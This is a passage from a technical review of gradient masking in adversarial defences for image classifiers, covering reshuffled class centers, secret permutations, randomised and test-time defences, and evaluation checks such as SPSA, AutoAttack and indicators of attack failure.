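Randomly assigning centers to classes once changes little, because the network just learns the new targets. Constantly reshuffling them during training destroys the class signal unless the network also receives the current assignment. Reshuffling them each time the network makes a prediction can make attacks fail, but mainly by withholding information from the attacker.

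### Reshuffling without telling the network

Suppose the designer draws a new permutation for every batch of training images, and the network sees only the images. The target for a cat is then equally likely to be any of the k centers. For a feature vector v, the expected squared loss is

(1/k) · Σᵢ ½ ‖v − μᵢ‖² = ½ ‖v − μ̄‖² + constant

where μ̄ is the mean of all the centers. The class of the image doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the same feature vector is best for every image. In a simplex centered on the origin, μ̄ is zero. With a center norm of 10, a feature vector on one of the centers has an expected loss of 100, while one at the origin has a loss of 50. Training therefore pulls every image to the origin, where all ten centers are equally close and the network can only guess.

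Occasional reshuffling is less destructive. If the designer uses a random permutation for a share q of the batches and the original assignment for the rest, the average target for class y is (1 − q)·μ_y. In the MMC defence, this reduces the margin from 111 to 111·(1 − q). At q = 0.25 the margin is 83, just small enough for 32-bit arithmetic to store the wrong class's probability at full precision, so reshuffling does reduce masking here. But the designer could get the same average targets by making the centers 25% shorter, without adding noise to the training. Shortening the centers, like any other rescaling of the features, wouldn't remove any adversarial examples.

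A designer might also reshuffle only once per pass through the data. The network then has time to learn each assignment before the next one replaces it. After the last reshuffle, it trains with one fixed random assignment.

### Giving the network the permutation

If the network receives the permutation along with the image, it can learn to use the permutation. With simplex centers, it could compute one feature vector per image and then apply the rotation or reflection that matches the current permutation. This amounts to one classifier with many output heads, so an image misclassified by one head is also misclassified by the others.

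Researchers use this kind of reshuffling in few-shot learning, where a network sees a few labelled examples of new classes and must then classify further images. Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020) explain why it helps in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*. If dogs are class 0 and cats class 1 in one task, and the numbers are swapped in the next, no fixed classifier can solve both, so the network has to work out the numbering from the labelled examples. With ten classes and a uniformly random permutation, those examples have to supply log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of information about an image's class number, because the image alone provides none.

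Rajendran and colleagues tested this on Mini-ImageNet, with one example of each of five classes. Accuracy was 30% when the class numbers never changed and 43% when only their order changed between tasks. Drawing new groups of classes as well raised it to 46%. *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (2026) describes a related design that draws label vectors at random from a large dictionary for each task and attaches them to the examples. In both cases, shuffling stops the network from memorising a fixed numbering, but neither method fixes masked gradients.

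### A secret permutation at prediction time

A designer could also train the network with shuffled outputs and keep the permutation π secret. A server would run the network and translate its answer back:

predicted class = π⁻¹(the output with the largest logit)

If the server permutes the class centers at prediction time and correctly undoes the permutation, the user gets the same answer as before for both clean and altered images. Every adversarial example therefore still works, even if the server draws a new permutation for each request.

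Secrecy can still make an attack fail. Suppose the network correctly classifies an image as a cat with probability close to 1, and the attacker mistakes the truck output for the cat output. PGD then raises −log p_truck, whose gradient is almost exactly ∇ₓ(z_cat − z_truck). Each step raises the cat logit relative to the truck logit, so the attack strengthens the correct prediction. An evaluator who makes this mistake will report nearly perfect robustness. An untargeted attack can avoid it by moving away from whichever class the network predicts for the clean image.

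Zhao, Fu and colleagues proposed something close to secret centers in *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network* (2018). They give each class a random string of bits and use a squared loss to train the network to output the string for each image's class. The system rejects any image whose output matches none of the strings. On MNIST, clean accuracy was 98.62%, compared with 99.25% for an ordinary network. The system rejected or correctly classified between 94% and 99% of adversarial examples from three attacks.

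Those attacks used examples computed on the ordinary network, without knowledge of the secret strings. Zhao and colleagues argue that their method differs from gradient masking because the new targets move the decision boundary, so the attacker no longer knows in which direction to perturb an image. Random strings can move the boundary, unlike a permutation of a simplex. But the new boundary may be just as close to the images as the old one, and examples made for a different network can't show how close it is.

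Keeping a key secret is a legitimate security assumption. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) bases key-based defences on the cryptographic principle that the attacker may know the whole system except the key. It also acknowledges that carefully designed attacks can bypass an earlier defence of this kind.

AI-Guardian, a defence presented at a leading security conference in 2023, relied on a secret permutation of the class labels. Its network had learned to give permuted labels to images stamped with a secret pattern. The system stamped each image, ran the network, and reversed the permutation to recover the label. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023) found that AI-Guardian was no more robust than an undefended network.

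### Averaging over the randomness

Some defences make random choices that they don't undo. For example, a designer could train several networks with different center assignments and pick one at random for each prediction. The gradient would then depend on the draw, and a step that works against one network might fail against another. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues used against random resizing and padding, estimates the average gradient from m random draws θ₁ to θₘ:

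∇ₓ E[L(f_θ(x), y)] ≈ (1/m) · Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(f_θⱼ(x), y)

The attack then takes an ordinary PGD step in the averaged direction. Each step costs m gradient computations instead of one.

Too few draws can make a defence look stronger than it is. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a randomised defence, reports that raising the number of draws from five to 20 lowered the defence's robust accuracy by about 19 percentage points at budgets between 4/255 and 8/255. Accuracy was still falling between ten and 20 draws. A more recent randomised defence, in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), kept 76.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD with five draws per step. The two defences work differently, but the DRIFT result is a reason to repeat the 2026 test with more draws.

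Averaging is often unnecessary, however. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues repeated published attacks on five randomised defences without averaging (*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, NeurIPS 2022). They took more or smaller steps where necessary, and the attacks still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images. The original attack on random resizing and padding had used 30,000 gradient computations per image, but 200 were enough. An attack with many small steps involves many random draws, so it averages over them anyway.

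EOT helped when there was more randomness. Against a defence that added strong Gaussian noise to each image, an attack using 100 steps with ten draws per step succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw per step.

### Why randomness adds so little robustness

Gao and colleagues also explain why random preprocessing tends to lose its protective effect. A network that hasn't been trained with the random changes makes more mistakes on clean images, so designers train it to give the same answer regardless of the changes. But if that training succeeds, the randomness can't protect the network.

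They prove this for a simple case with one-dimensional inputs from two classes, centered at −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 1. The defence adds random noise with a mean of 1. The following table applies their formulas to a perturbation budget of 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 1:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive the attack | Robust accuracy |
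|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise added, boundary adjusted to it | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| The same, with a majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The noise causes mistakes on clean inputs, and robust accuracy over all inputs is lower than with no defence. The noise appears to help in the third column, which Gao and colleagues use to measure robustness. Adjusting the classifier and taking a majority vote restores clean accuracy, and the apparent gain disappears.

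If the server undoes a secret permutation, its answer never depends on which permutation was drawn, so there is no variation to produce even the temporary gain in the second row.

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested whether three randomised defences needed randomness. They fixed the random seed so that each defence used the same noise for every prediction. Two of the defences stayed about as robust, though the one based on voting needed at least five noisy copies of each image. The third, a diffusion model that cleans images, had 88% accuracy when fully random, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two. With three patterns, it matched the random version.

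New randomness at each prediction also gives an attacker more chances. If a defence classifies an altered image correctly with probability p on each attempt, it gets all N attempts right with probability pᴺ. At p = 0.9, an attacker who submits the same image 20 times has an 88% chance of causing at least one misclassification. Picking at random among differently shuffled networks would have this problem whenever the networks disagree about an image.

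### Centers that follow the network's own predictions

Centers can also change at prediction time if the network computes them from the images it is currently classifying. The network first guesses the class of each image in a batch. It then averages the features of the images assigned to each class and classifies every image again by its distance to these averages.

This can hide the decision boundary without moving it. Take four images with one-dimensional features at 0, 1, 9 and 10, and a first classifier that assigns everything below 5 to class A and everything above to class B. A fifth image changes the centers when it crosses 5:

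| Feature of fifth image | First guess | Center of A | Center of B | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | A | 1.97 | 9.5 | A, closer by 1.67 |
| 5.1 | B | 0.5 | 8.03 | B, closer by 1.67 |

The final prediction changes at 5, where the first guess does, so the second step hasn't removed any adversarial examples. But the distances would mislead an attacker who watches them. Just before the boundary, A is still closer by 1.5, and at the rate this lead is shrinking, the boundary would appear to be at 5.9.

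The hard choice of a class creates another problem: like rounding, it has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. An attacker can get round this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the smooth stand-in that worked against thermometer encoding. In the simplest case, a defence processes the image with a function g that changes it only slightly, and then classifies it with f. The attacker treats the derivative of g as 1:

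∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

For a hard choice of class, the softmax probabilities are a natural substitute in the backward pass. The resulting gradients aren't exact, so the attack may need more steps. BPDA also doesn't remove the jump in the table above, because the forward pass still uses the hard choice.

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), Croce, Gowal and colleagues studied a defence that adjusted each image to make the network more confident in the class it had already predicted. Apart from rare numerical errors, this can't change the prediction, but it flattens the loss. The designers reported 79.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. An attack that used only the predicted labels reduced this to 66.6%, the same as without the defence. In all, Croce and colleagues examined nine defences that adapt at prediction time and found that none improved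 significantly on good fixed networks.

### When other images affect the prediction

If centers depend on the batch, an image's label can change with the other images in that batch. An attacker may be able to exploit this without altering the target image. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) analyses this problem in networks that normalise features with the current batch's mean and variance, and derives the change to one image that most affects the prediction for another. *MedBN* (2024) describes the same risk. Class averages are vulnerable for the same reason, especially when a class has only a few images in the batch.

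The attacker also has to deal with a classifier that changes whenever the images change. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) therefore let the attacker alter the whole batch, let the defence adapt to the altered images, and then measured accuracy. They designed attacks to work against several versions of the adapted network at once. Under these attacks, a defence called DENT added less than three percentage points of robust accuracy to adversarially trained networks, compared with an apparent gain of more than 20 points under AutoAttack.

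However, adversarially retraining the network on each new batch with fresh private randomness gave a significant gain against every attack that Chen and colleagues tried. Unlike reshuffling the centers of a trained network, this method changes the network's weights.

### A classifier with stored and batch-level prototypes

In June 2026, Kai Wang proposed a classifier that combines fixed and changing centers, in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*. It works in four steps:

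1. An ordinary last layer guesses the class of every image in the batch.
2. The classifier averages the features of the images assigned to each class, which gives the batch-level prototypes.
3. A learned linear layer mixes these with stored prototypes, which are running averages from training based on the true labels.
4. The classifier assigns each image to the closest mixed prototype.

Wang first tried batch-level prototypes alone and found that they only appeared robust. Adversarial examples made for the ordinary last layer also fooled the new classifier, as the one-dimensional example suggests. The stored prototypes are meant to fix this because they don't change with the first guess.

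Wang warns that the full classifier still obfuscates gradients, and attacks it through two substitutes. One is the network with its ordinary last layer. The other replaces the hard choice of class with softmax probabilities in both the forward and backward computation, which removes the jumps. Wang then tests the resulting images on the real classifier and adds Square Attack, which needs no gradients. The networks had already been adversarially trained by other researchers. The table shows their robust accuracy with the original and the new classifier:

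| Data set and budget | Network | Original | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (Zekai Wang) | 71.3% | 72.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (Jia) | 58.0% | 63.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 38.6% | 39.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 42.7% | 43.1% |
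| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-34-20 | 31.5% | 33.3% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 58.3% | 60.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-L | 58.5% | 60.5% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-T | 48.1% | 49.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-B | 33.0% | 35.7% |

Robust accuracy rose in every case, by 0.4 to 5.6 percentage points. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 1.1 to 2.5 points. On the Swin-L network, classifying by distance without the step that estimates the stored prototypes or the mixing layer gave only 55.1%, worse than the original classifier.

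The gains may not all come from the prototypes, because only the new classifiers received an extra round of adversarial training. Some gains are also very small. Wang tested 2,500 CIFAR images, a quarter of the total, so a gain of 0.4 points corresponds to ten images. Wang also ran the attacks for 40 steps instead of the usual 100. Wang estimates that the shortened tests raised scores by about half a point, and argues that the comparison is fair because every network was tested the same way. But a classifier with obfuscated gradients may need more steps than an ordinary one.

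Another problem with the substitutes is that adversarial examples made against them don't always fool the real classifier. The result also depends on which images the evaluator transfers. Croce and colleagues found that when AutoAttack fails against the substitute, it returns the clean image by default, even though its best attempt might have fooled the real defence. In one of their case studies, a defence scored 60.9% with AutoAttack's images and 52.2% with images from an attack that always returned its best attempt. Wang doesn't say which images the substitute attacks returned, or give separate results for each attack.

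Wang also doesn't report how the test batches were composed. This could matter a great deal on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. In a batch of 64 images, the size Wang used for training, at least 936 classes have no images assigned to them, so the formula sets their batch-level prototypes to zero. If the classifier processes a single image, the class guessed by the ordinary last layer gets that image's own features as its prototype, and every other class gets zero. The first guess could then strongly influence the final one. Wang reports no tests with different batch sizes or mixtures of clean and altered images, and no attacks that change one image to alter the prediction for another.

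## Which tests separate masked from real robustness?

A robust network and a network with masked gradients can have the same accuracy under PGD, but they respond differently to other tests. If the robustness is real, stronger attacks lower accuracy only slightly, larger perturbation budgets lower it a lot, and gradient-free attacks do no better than gradient-based ones. Athalye and colleagues turned these expectations into a checklist in 2018, and later researchers added direct checks of the gradient. Each test misses some kinds of masking, so a network that passes all of them may still not be robust.

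### One step against many

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* compares several attacks on CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives accuracy in per cent, at a budget of 8/255 except in the fourth column:

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | PGD at 16/255 | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 97.5 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained on PGD examples (8/255) | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 8.0 | 39.0 | 27.5 |
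| Adversarial training with extra data (Carmon) | 88.0 | 66.5 | 59.0 | 33.0 | 65.0 | 57.0 |
| Trained on FGSM examples (16/255) | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Weight gradients clipped in training | 93.0 | 54.0 | 11.5 | 4.0 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| Feature scattering | 87.0 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 61.5 | 67.0 | 39.0 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.5 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 39.0 |

In a robust network the loss changes smoothly within the budget, so FGSM's single step and PGD's many small ones give similar results, as in the second and third rows. The network trained on FGSM examples was more accurate under FGSM than on clean images, but PGD fooled it every time. Its gradient led to a sharp peak in the loss very close to the image, and FGSM's full-sized step overshot that peak.

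If accuracy is much higher under FGSM than under PGD, the FGSM score is unreliable, but the PGD score may still be right. Undefended networks can show this gap too. The ordinary ResNet-18 kept 43% accuracy under FGSM and none under PGD. It is more worrying if PGD fools fewer images than FGSM. PGD can correct its direction between steps, so it should fool at least as many, and if it doesn't, it is probably stuck or using a bad step size.

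Comparing accuracy under FGSM and PGD doesn't help when both attacks follow the same unsuitable loss. Adversarial interpolation, a published defence, had similar accuracy under FGSM (76.0%) and PGD (73.5%), but AutoAttack reduced it to 39.0%.

### Larger budgets

If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square. A working attack should therefore reduce any network's accuracy to zero at a large enough budget. If accuracy stays above zero, levels off early or rises, the attack is failing.

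Only adversarial interpolation failed this test in the comparison above, with 4% accuracy under PGD without a budget. Feature scattering passed, although PGD overstated its robust accuracy at 8/255 by 28.5 points. The slope of accuracy against budget was more informative. When the budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, PGD accuracy fell from 59% to 33% in Carmon's network, but only from 67.5% to 61.5% with feature scattering. A shallow slope is a reason to try a different loss, but it doesn't prove masking, because a very robust network would also have one at small budgets.

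Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, used 400 steps of PGD on ImageNet to attack several defences that compress and decompress each image before classifying it. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, accuracy was below 2% for JPEG and for both versions of a learned compression model called CRDR. With another learned model, Hyperprior, it was 77.84%, compared with 79.20% on clean images. Because the attack barely lowered Hyperprior's accuracy at such a large budget, its failure at a smaller one can't be evidence of robustness.

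### More steps and restarts

If an attack stops too early, the defence's measured accuracy will be too high. If the measurement is reliable, extra steps and new random starting points should change it very little. For example, ten steps were too few for the more realistic version of CRDR. At 4/255, its accuracy fell from 36.1% after ten steps to 23.3% after 50, 20.8% after 100, 19.9% after 200 and 19.2% after 400.

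A stable score shows only that the attack used cannot lower accuracy any further. Hyperprior's accuracy was also stable, because its gradients were useless at every step. Croce and Hein found that the loss in PGD with a fixed step size usually levels off after a few iterations, often well below what another attack can reach. They recommend against judging an attack's strength by its number of steps.

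The step size that works best for an attack can be a sign of gradient masking. In one comparison, the networks on which an extreme step of twice the perturbation budget worked best were mainly ones with masked gradients. A step that large carries the attack from one edge of the permitted range to the other, so it can jump over a misleading region near the image.

### SPSA

Black-box attacks use less information than white-box attacks, so they should succeed less often. If they succeed more often, the gradients are probably misleading the white-box attack. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) is useful for this comparison because it follows the same loss as PGD but estimates the gradient from the network's outputs:

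ĝ(x) = (1/m) · Σⱼ [ L(x + α·Δⱼ) − L(x − α·Δⱼ) ] / (2α) · Δⱼ

Each Δⱼ is a list of randomly chosen +1s and −1s, one per pixel value. The attack moves all the pixels at once by a small distance α in the direction Δⱼ, then by the same distance from the original image in the opposite direction. It divides the difference in loss by the distance between these two points to get a slope, then multiplies the slope by Δⱼ to estimate the gradient for each pixel. A single estimate is very noisy because each pixel's value includes the effects of all the others. These effects have random signs, so they tend to cancel when the attack averages over m directions.

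An SPSA attack that estimates the gradient from few directions may be too weak to expose masking. If all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient have the same size, the estimated sign is correct for about 61% of them with 256 directions and about 95% with 8,192. Using 8,192 directions requires 16,384 runs of the network for a single step.

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, used SPSA to check classifiers that score an image by its similarity to the training images. They found SPSA weaker than PGD on every model except one, a Laplacian random feature classifier. This model approximates the similarities with a large number of random waves. Its accuracy on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in ten classes, was very different under the two attacks:

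| Budget | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.43% | 89.43% |
| 1/255 | 87.22% | 77.11% |
| 4/255 | 85.84% | 56.25% |
| 8/255 | 84.62% | 30.12% |
| 20/255 | 81.08% | 8.55% |
| 55/255 | 59.37% | 8.04% |

Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the frequencies of the waves, which come from a distribution with many extreme values. A one-pixel example shows how high frequencies can mislead PGD but not SPSA. Suppose the loss is

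L(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x)

The loss rises steadily, with tiny ripples on top. Its exact slope is 1 + 10·cos(1000x), which is negative at about 47% of points, so PGD often steps the wrong way. SPSA with α = 0.01 measures the slope over a distance longer than the ripples, so its estimate, about 1 − 0.54·cos(1000x), is always positive.

For their other models, Yadav and colleagues conclude that SPSA's weakness confirms the absence of masking. This conclusion is too strong, because SPSA can be so much weaker than PGD that it could easily miss a moderate amount of masking. On a support vector machine with the Laplacian kernel, accuracy at 40/255 was 69.24% under SPSA and 11.37% under PGD.

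SPSA estimates gradients from loss values, so any fault in the loss also affects SPSA. A model trained with adversarial interpolation kept 73.0% accuracy under SPSA and 73.5% under PGD, but only 39.0% under AutoAttack. Very large logits can also make SPSA's gradient estimate zero, because the cross-entropy loss can round to zero at both x + α·Δ and x − α·Δ.

### Square Attack, transferred images and random search

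Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps a change if it improves the attack's loss, so it doesn't need to estimate a gradient. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, flags an evaluation when Square Attack lowers accuracy more than the gradient-based attacks do.

Square Attack can slightly outperform gradient-based attacks even on a network with real robustness. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network whose robust accuracy has a proven lower bound of 93.32%. Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 93.97%, while the best gradient-based attack reduced it to 94.88%. The gradient-based attacks missed some adversarial examples, but the network's true robust accuracy is at most 0.65 percentage points below Square Attack's result. A gap of 50 points between the attacks would mean that the gradient-based attacks had greatly overstated the network's robustness.

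Adversarial images transferred from another model are another check. Räber and colleagues made theirs by attacking the classifier without the compression step. At 4/255, these images reduced Hyperprior's accuracy to 48.76%, while an attack through the whole defence left it at 78.84%. The compression step was clearly masking the gradient. An attack that replaced that step's gradient with one from a trained substitute then reduced accuracy to 0.98%.

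A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the model used to create the adversarial images and the model being tested may have different weaknesses. With JPEG compression as the defence, a transfer attack left 65.68% accuracy, while a white-box attack left 8.72%.

Random search is an even simpler test, in which the evaluator tries many random changes within the budget. If one of them fools the network on an image that PGD couldn't break, the gradient-based attack has failed. But random search rarely succeeds in high dimensions, so its failure is very weak evidence that the network is robust. Suppose the margin depends equally on all 3,072 pixel values. The best permitted change then moves the margin 96 times as far as a typical random change, because the random changes to individual pixels mostly cancel out. If an attacker needs half of the maximum effect, random search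 would need a draw 48 standard deviations from the average.

### AutoAttack

Because different attacks fail on different defences, Croce and Hein combined four in AutoAttack. It counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is PGD with an automatic step size. It suits defences that make random choices, but very large logits can stop it.
- **Targeted APGD with DLR** aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. Its loss doesn't depend on the scale of the logits.
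- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, also for nine wrong classes. It is independent of scale too, but it needs a usable gradient of the logits.
- **Square Attack** gets 5,000 queries per image and needs no gradients.

APGD starts with steps of twice the budget so it can explore the whole permitted range. It checks its progress at set points, the first after 22% of the steps. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

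The following table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The budget is 8/255, or 0.031 for Xiao's network:

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center-based ResNet-110 (Pang) | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Chan | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Xiao | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
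| Adversarial training (Madry) | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |

On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient-based attacks give accuracies within half a point of each other, and Square Attack is weaker, as expected. On the other networks, at least one attack fails badly. On Pang's network, Square Attack left accuracy more than 50 points lower than APGD with cross-entropy did, which alone would have exposed the masking. In the fourth row, DLR and FAB left similar accuracy but broke partly different images, so combining attacks also gives a lower accuracy than either one alone.

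AutoAttack's fixed settings can still miss weaknesses. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes "imbalanced gradients", where one term of the loss dominates the gradient and pushes the attack in a poor direction. It reports that an attack designed for this problem did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

### Zeros, gradient norms and the scale of the logits

An evaluator can also inspect the gradient directly. Many exact zeros are the clearest warning of masking, whether they come from a rounding step, very large logits or a fault in the code.

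The overall size of the gradient is harder to interpret. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, the average gradient norm was 0.020 for the network trained on PGD examples at 8/255 and 0.742 for the one trained on FGSM examples. A small norm can accompany real robustness because the loss of a robust network rises slowly. A very large norm can mean that the loss rises sharply and then falls again. Adversarial interpolation masks gradients, but its norm was 0.022, close to that of the PGD-trained network, so this measure did not reveal the masking.

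Dividing the logits by different constants isolates the effect of their scale. A robust network's score should hardly change, but the score can collapse if the apparent robustness came from large logits, as in the tests on center-based networks. Switching to a loss that ignores scale tests for much the same problem. Defensive distillation, an early defence that produces extreme softmax outputs, had 99% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but 0% under APGD with DLR. If neither change makes a difference, scale is probably not the problem, but the gradients may still be misleading for another reason.

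Räber and colleagues used a cruder test. They replaced the gradient through Hyperprior's compression step with a random vector and repeated the attack. At 16/255, accuracy was 76.58% with the random vector and 77.84% with the real gradient, so the real gradient was no more useful to the attack than noise. This test takes little compute and is easy to interpret, but it catches only severe masking, because a gradient could be much better than noise and still lead to a large overestimate of robustness.

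### Finite differences

A finite-difference check compares the computed gradient with a measured slope. The evaluator chooses a direction v of length 1, moves the image a short distance η forwards and backwards, and tests whether

v · ∇ₓL ≈ [ L(x + η·v) − L(x − η·v) ] / (2η)

A large disagreement suggests that the software is computing the wrong gradient or that the loss is jagged, while agreement shows only that the gradient is correct at that point. In the one-pixel example with ripples, a check at η = 0.00001 would agree almost perfectly with the exact slope, even though that slope points the wrong way nearly half the time. A check at η = 0.01 would disagree with it, so an evaluator should use several distances, including some close to the perturbation budget.

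The 2025 defence *DRIFT* shows that this check can easily mislead. It places small learned filters in front of an ImageNet classifier and applies them at random. Training pushes the filters' gradients to point in different directions, so an attack step that works against one filter is less likely to work against another. Even an exact gradient for each filter could therefore be a poor guide for an attack on the whole defence.

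The designers measured slopes in ten random directions per image, at distances of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The median mismatch between these slopes and those calculated from the gradient was between 0.005 and 0.008, and they concluded that the gradients were informative and not masked. But the slopes were probably no larger than the mismatch. At the usual resolution of 224 × 224 pixels, an image has 150,528 values, so a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. With the reported median gradient norm of 1.67, a typical slope is 1.67/√150,528, or about 0.004. Software that wrongly returned a gradient of zero for every image would therefore have produced a similar mismatch.

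The distances were also tiny. With a budget of 4/255, an attacker can move such an image by up to 6.1 in ℓ₂ distance, about 600 times the largest distance in the check. Measuring the slope along the gradient would have been more informative, since the expected slope there is 1.67 instead of 0.004.

### Plots of the loss

Evaluators often plot the loss around an image to see whether an attack could follow it. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* plots it along the gradient. The loss rises quickly and stays high in an undefended network, and rises much less in a robust one. In the networks with the most obvious masking, it rises sharply close to the image and then drops, which explains why FGSM overshoots.

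Two-dimensional plots show more of the surface but depend on the choice of directions and scale. The DRIFT plot is smooth and almost flat, which DRIFT's designers took as further evidence against masking. But the plot extends less than 0.02 from the image in ℓ₂ distance, while an attacker can move up to 6.1, and almost any differentiable function looks flat over such a short distance.

Räber and colleagues also measured how much the loss varied across their plots. The standard deviation was 0.054 for the classifier alone, 0.334 with the less realistic version of CRDR and 0.316 with the more realistic one. Because the last two figures are so close, they argue that realism doesn't add masking. The comparison supports that claim, but the standard deviation was about six times as high with compression as without it, so some masking may be present in both versions.

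### Measuring the degree of masking

Most of these tests give a warning or no warning. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* proposes continuous measures, so that researchers can compare networks without designing a new attack for each. The most successful were:

- **FGSM–PGD similarity**, the cosine of the angle between the changes that the two attacks make. A value of 1 means that they point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.
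- **PGD collinearity**, the average cosine between the changes at successive PGD steps. It is low when the attack keeps having to correct its course.

Linearisation error was also useful. It measures how far the predicted class's logit departs from the straight-line forecast that its gradient gives. A fourth measure, which compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at the nearest decision boundary, worked poorly. The results at 8/255 were:

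| Network | FGSM–PGD similarity | PGD collinearity | Linearisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 3.85 |
| Trained on PGD examples (8/255) | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Carmon | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Trained on FGSM examples (16/255) | 0.07 | 0.08 | 11.28 |
| Weight gradients clipped in training | 0.12 | 0.06 | 4.63 |
| Feature scattering | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.01 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.97 |

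The measures separate the two robust networks from the rest, and they flag feature scattering and adversarial interpolation, which SPSA missed. But the ordinary ResNet-18, which PGD breaks completely, scores as badly as the worst masked network. A poor value means the loss curves strongly near the image, which can happen even when PGD succeeds. The values also vary with the architecture, so an evaluator needs a robust network of the same type for comparison. If the gradient is exactly zero, neither attack changes the image, and the angle between the changes is undefined.

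Talluri's testing software includes two other quick measures. One, the first-order stationarity condition (FOSC), estimates how much further an attack could raise the loss if the loss were a straight line from its current point x′. Under the ℓ∞ norm, with g as the gradient at x′, it is

FOSC = ε · ‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x) · g

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. A value near zero normally means the attack has settled at a peak, while a high value means it stopped too early. But a zero gradient also gives a value of exactly zero, so a completely stalled attack looks like one that has converged.

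The other measure, RDI, estimates robustness from how well the classes separate in feature space, without running an attack. Talluri says it is about 30 times faster than PGD, but its inventors validated it only on convolutional networks. It is especially risky to use on center-based defences, because they train for this kind of separation and, as tests by Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues showed, can achieve it without becoming much more robust.

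### Indicators of attack failure

Other diagnostics examine the attack while it runs. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, define six warning signs and suggest a remedy for each:

| Indicator | When it triggers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is exactly zero, or computing it causes an error | Use a smooth substitute in the backward pass (BPDA) |
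| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within 0.001 of the image | Average over random draws (EOT) |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that failed | Return the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps | Use more steps or another step size |
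| Transfer failure | The image fools a substitute but not the real defence | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

The evaluator checks the first two indicators on ten images before running the full attack, and the next three afterwards. If the attack fails without triggering any of them, the evaluator removes the perturbation budget and runs the attack again. Silent success was a common software fault, which Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries.

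They tested the method on 100 images for each of seven defences, using the designers' original attacks and then their own corrected ones:

| Defence | Original accuracy | Main indicators | Accuracy after the remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | Unavailable gradients | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all (Xiao) | 67% | Unstable predictions, silent success | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | Unstable predictions, silent success | 0% |
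| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48% | Incomplete optimisation | 0% |
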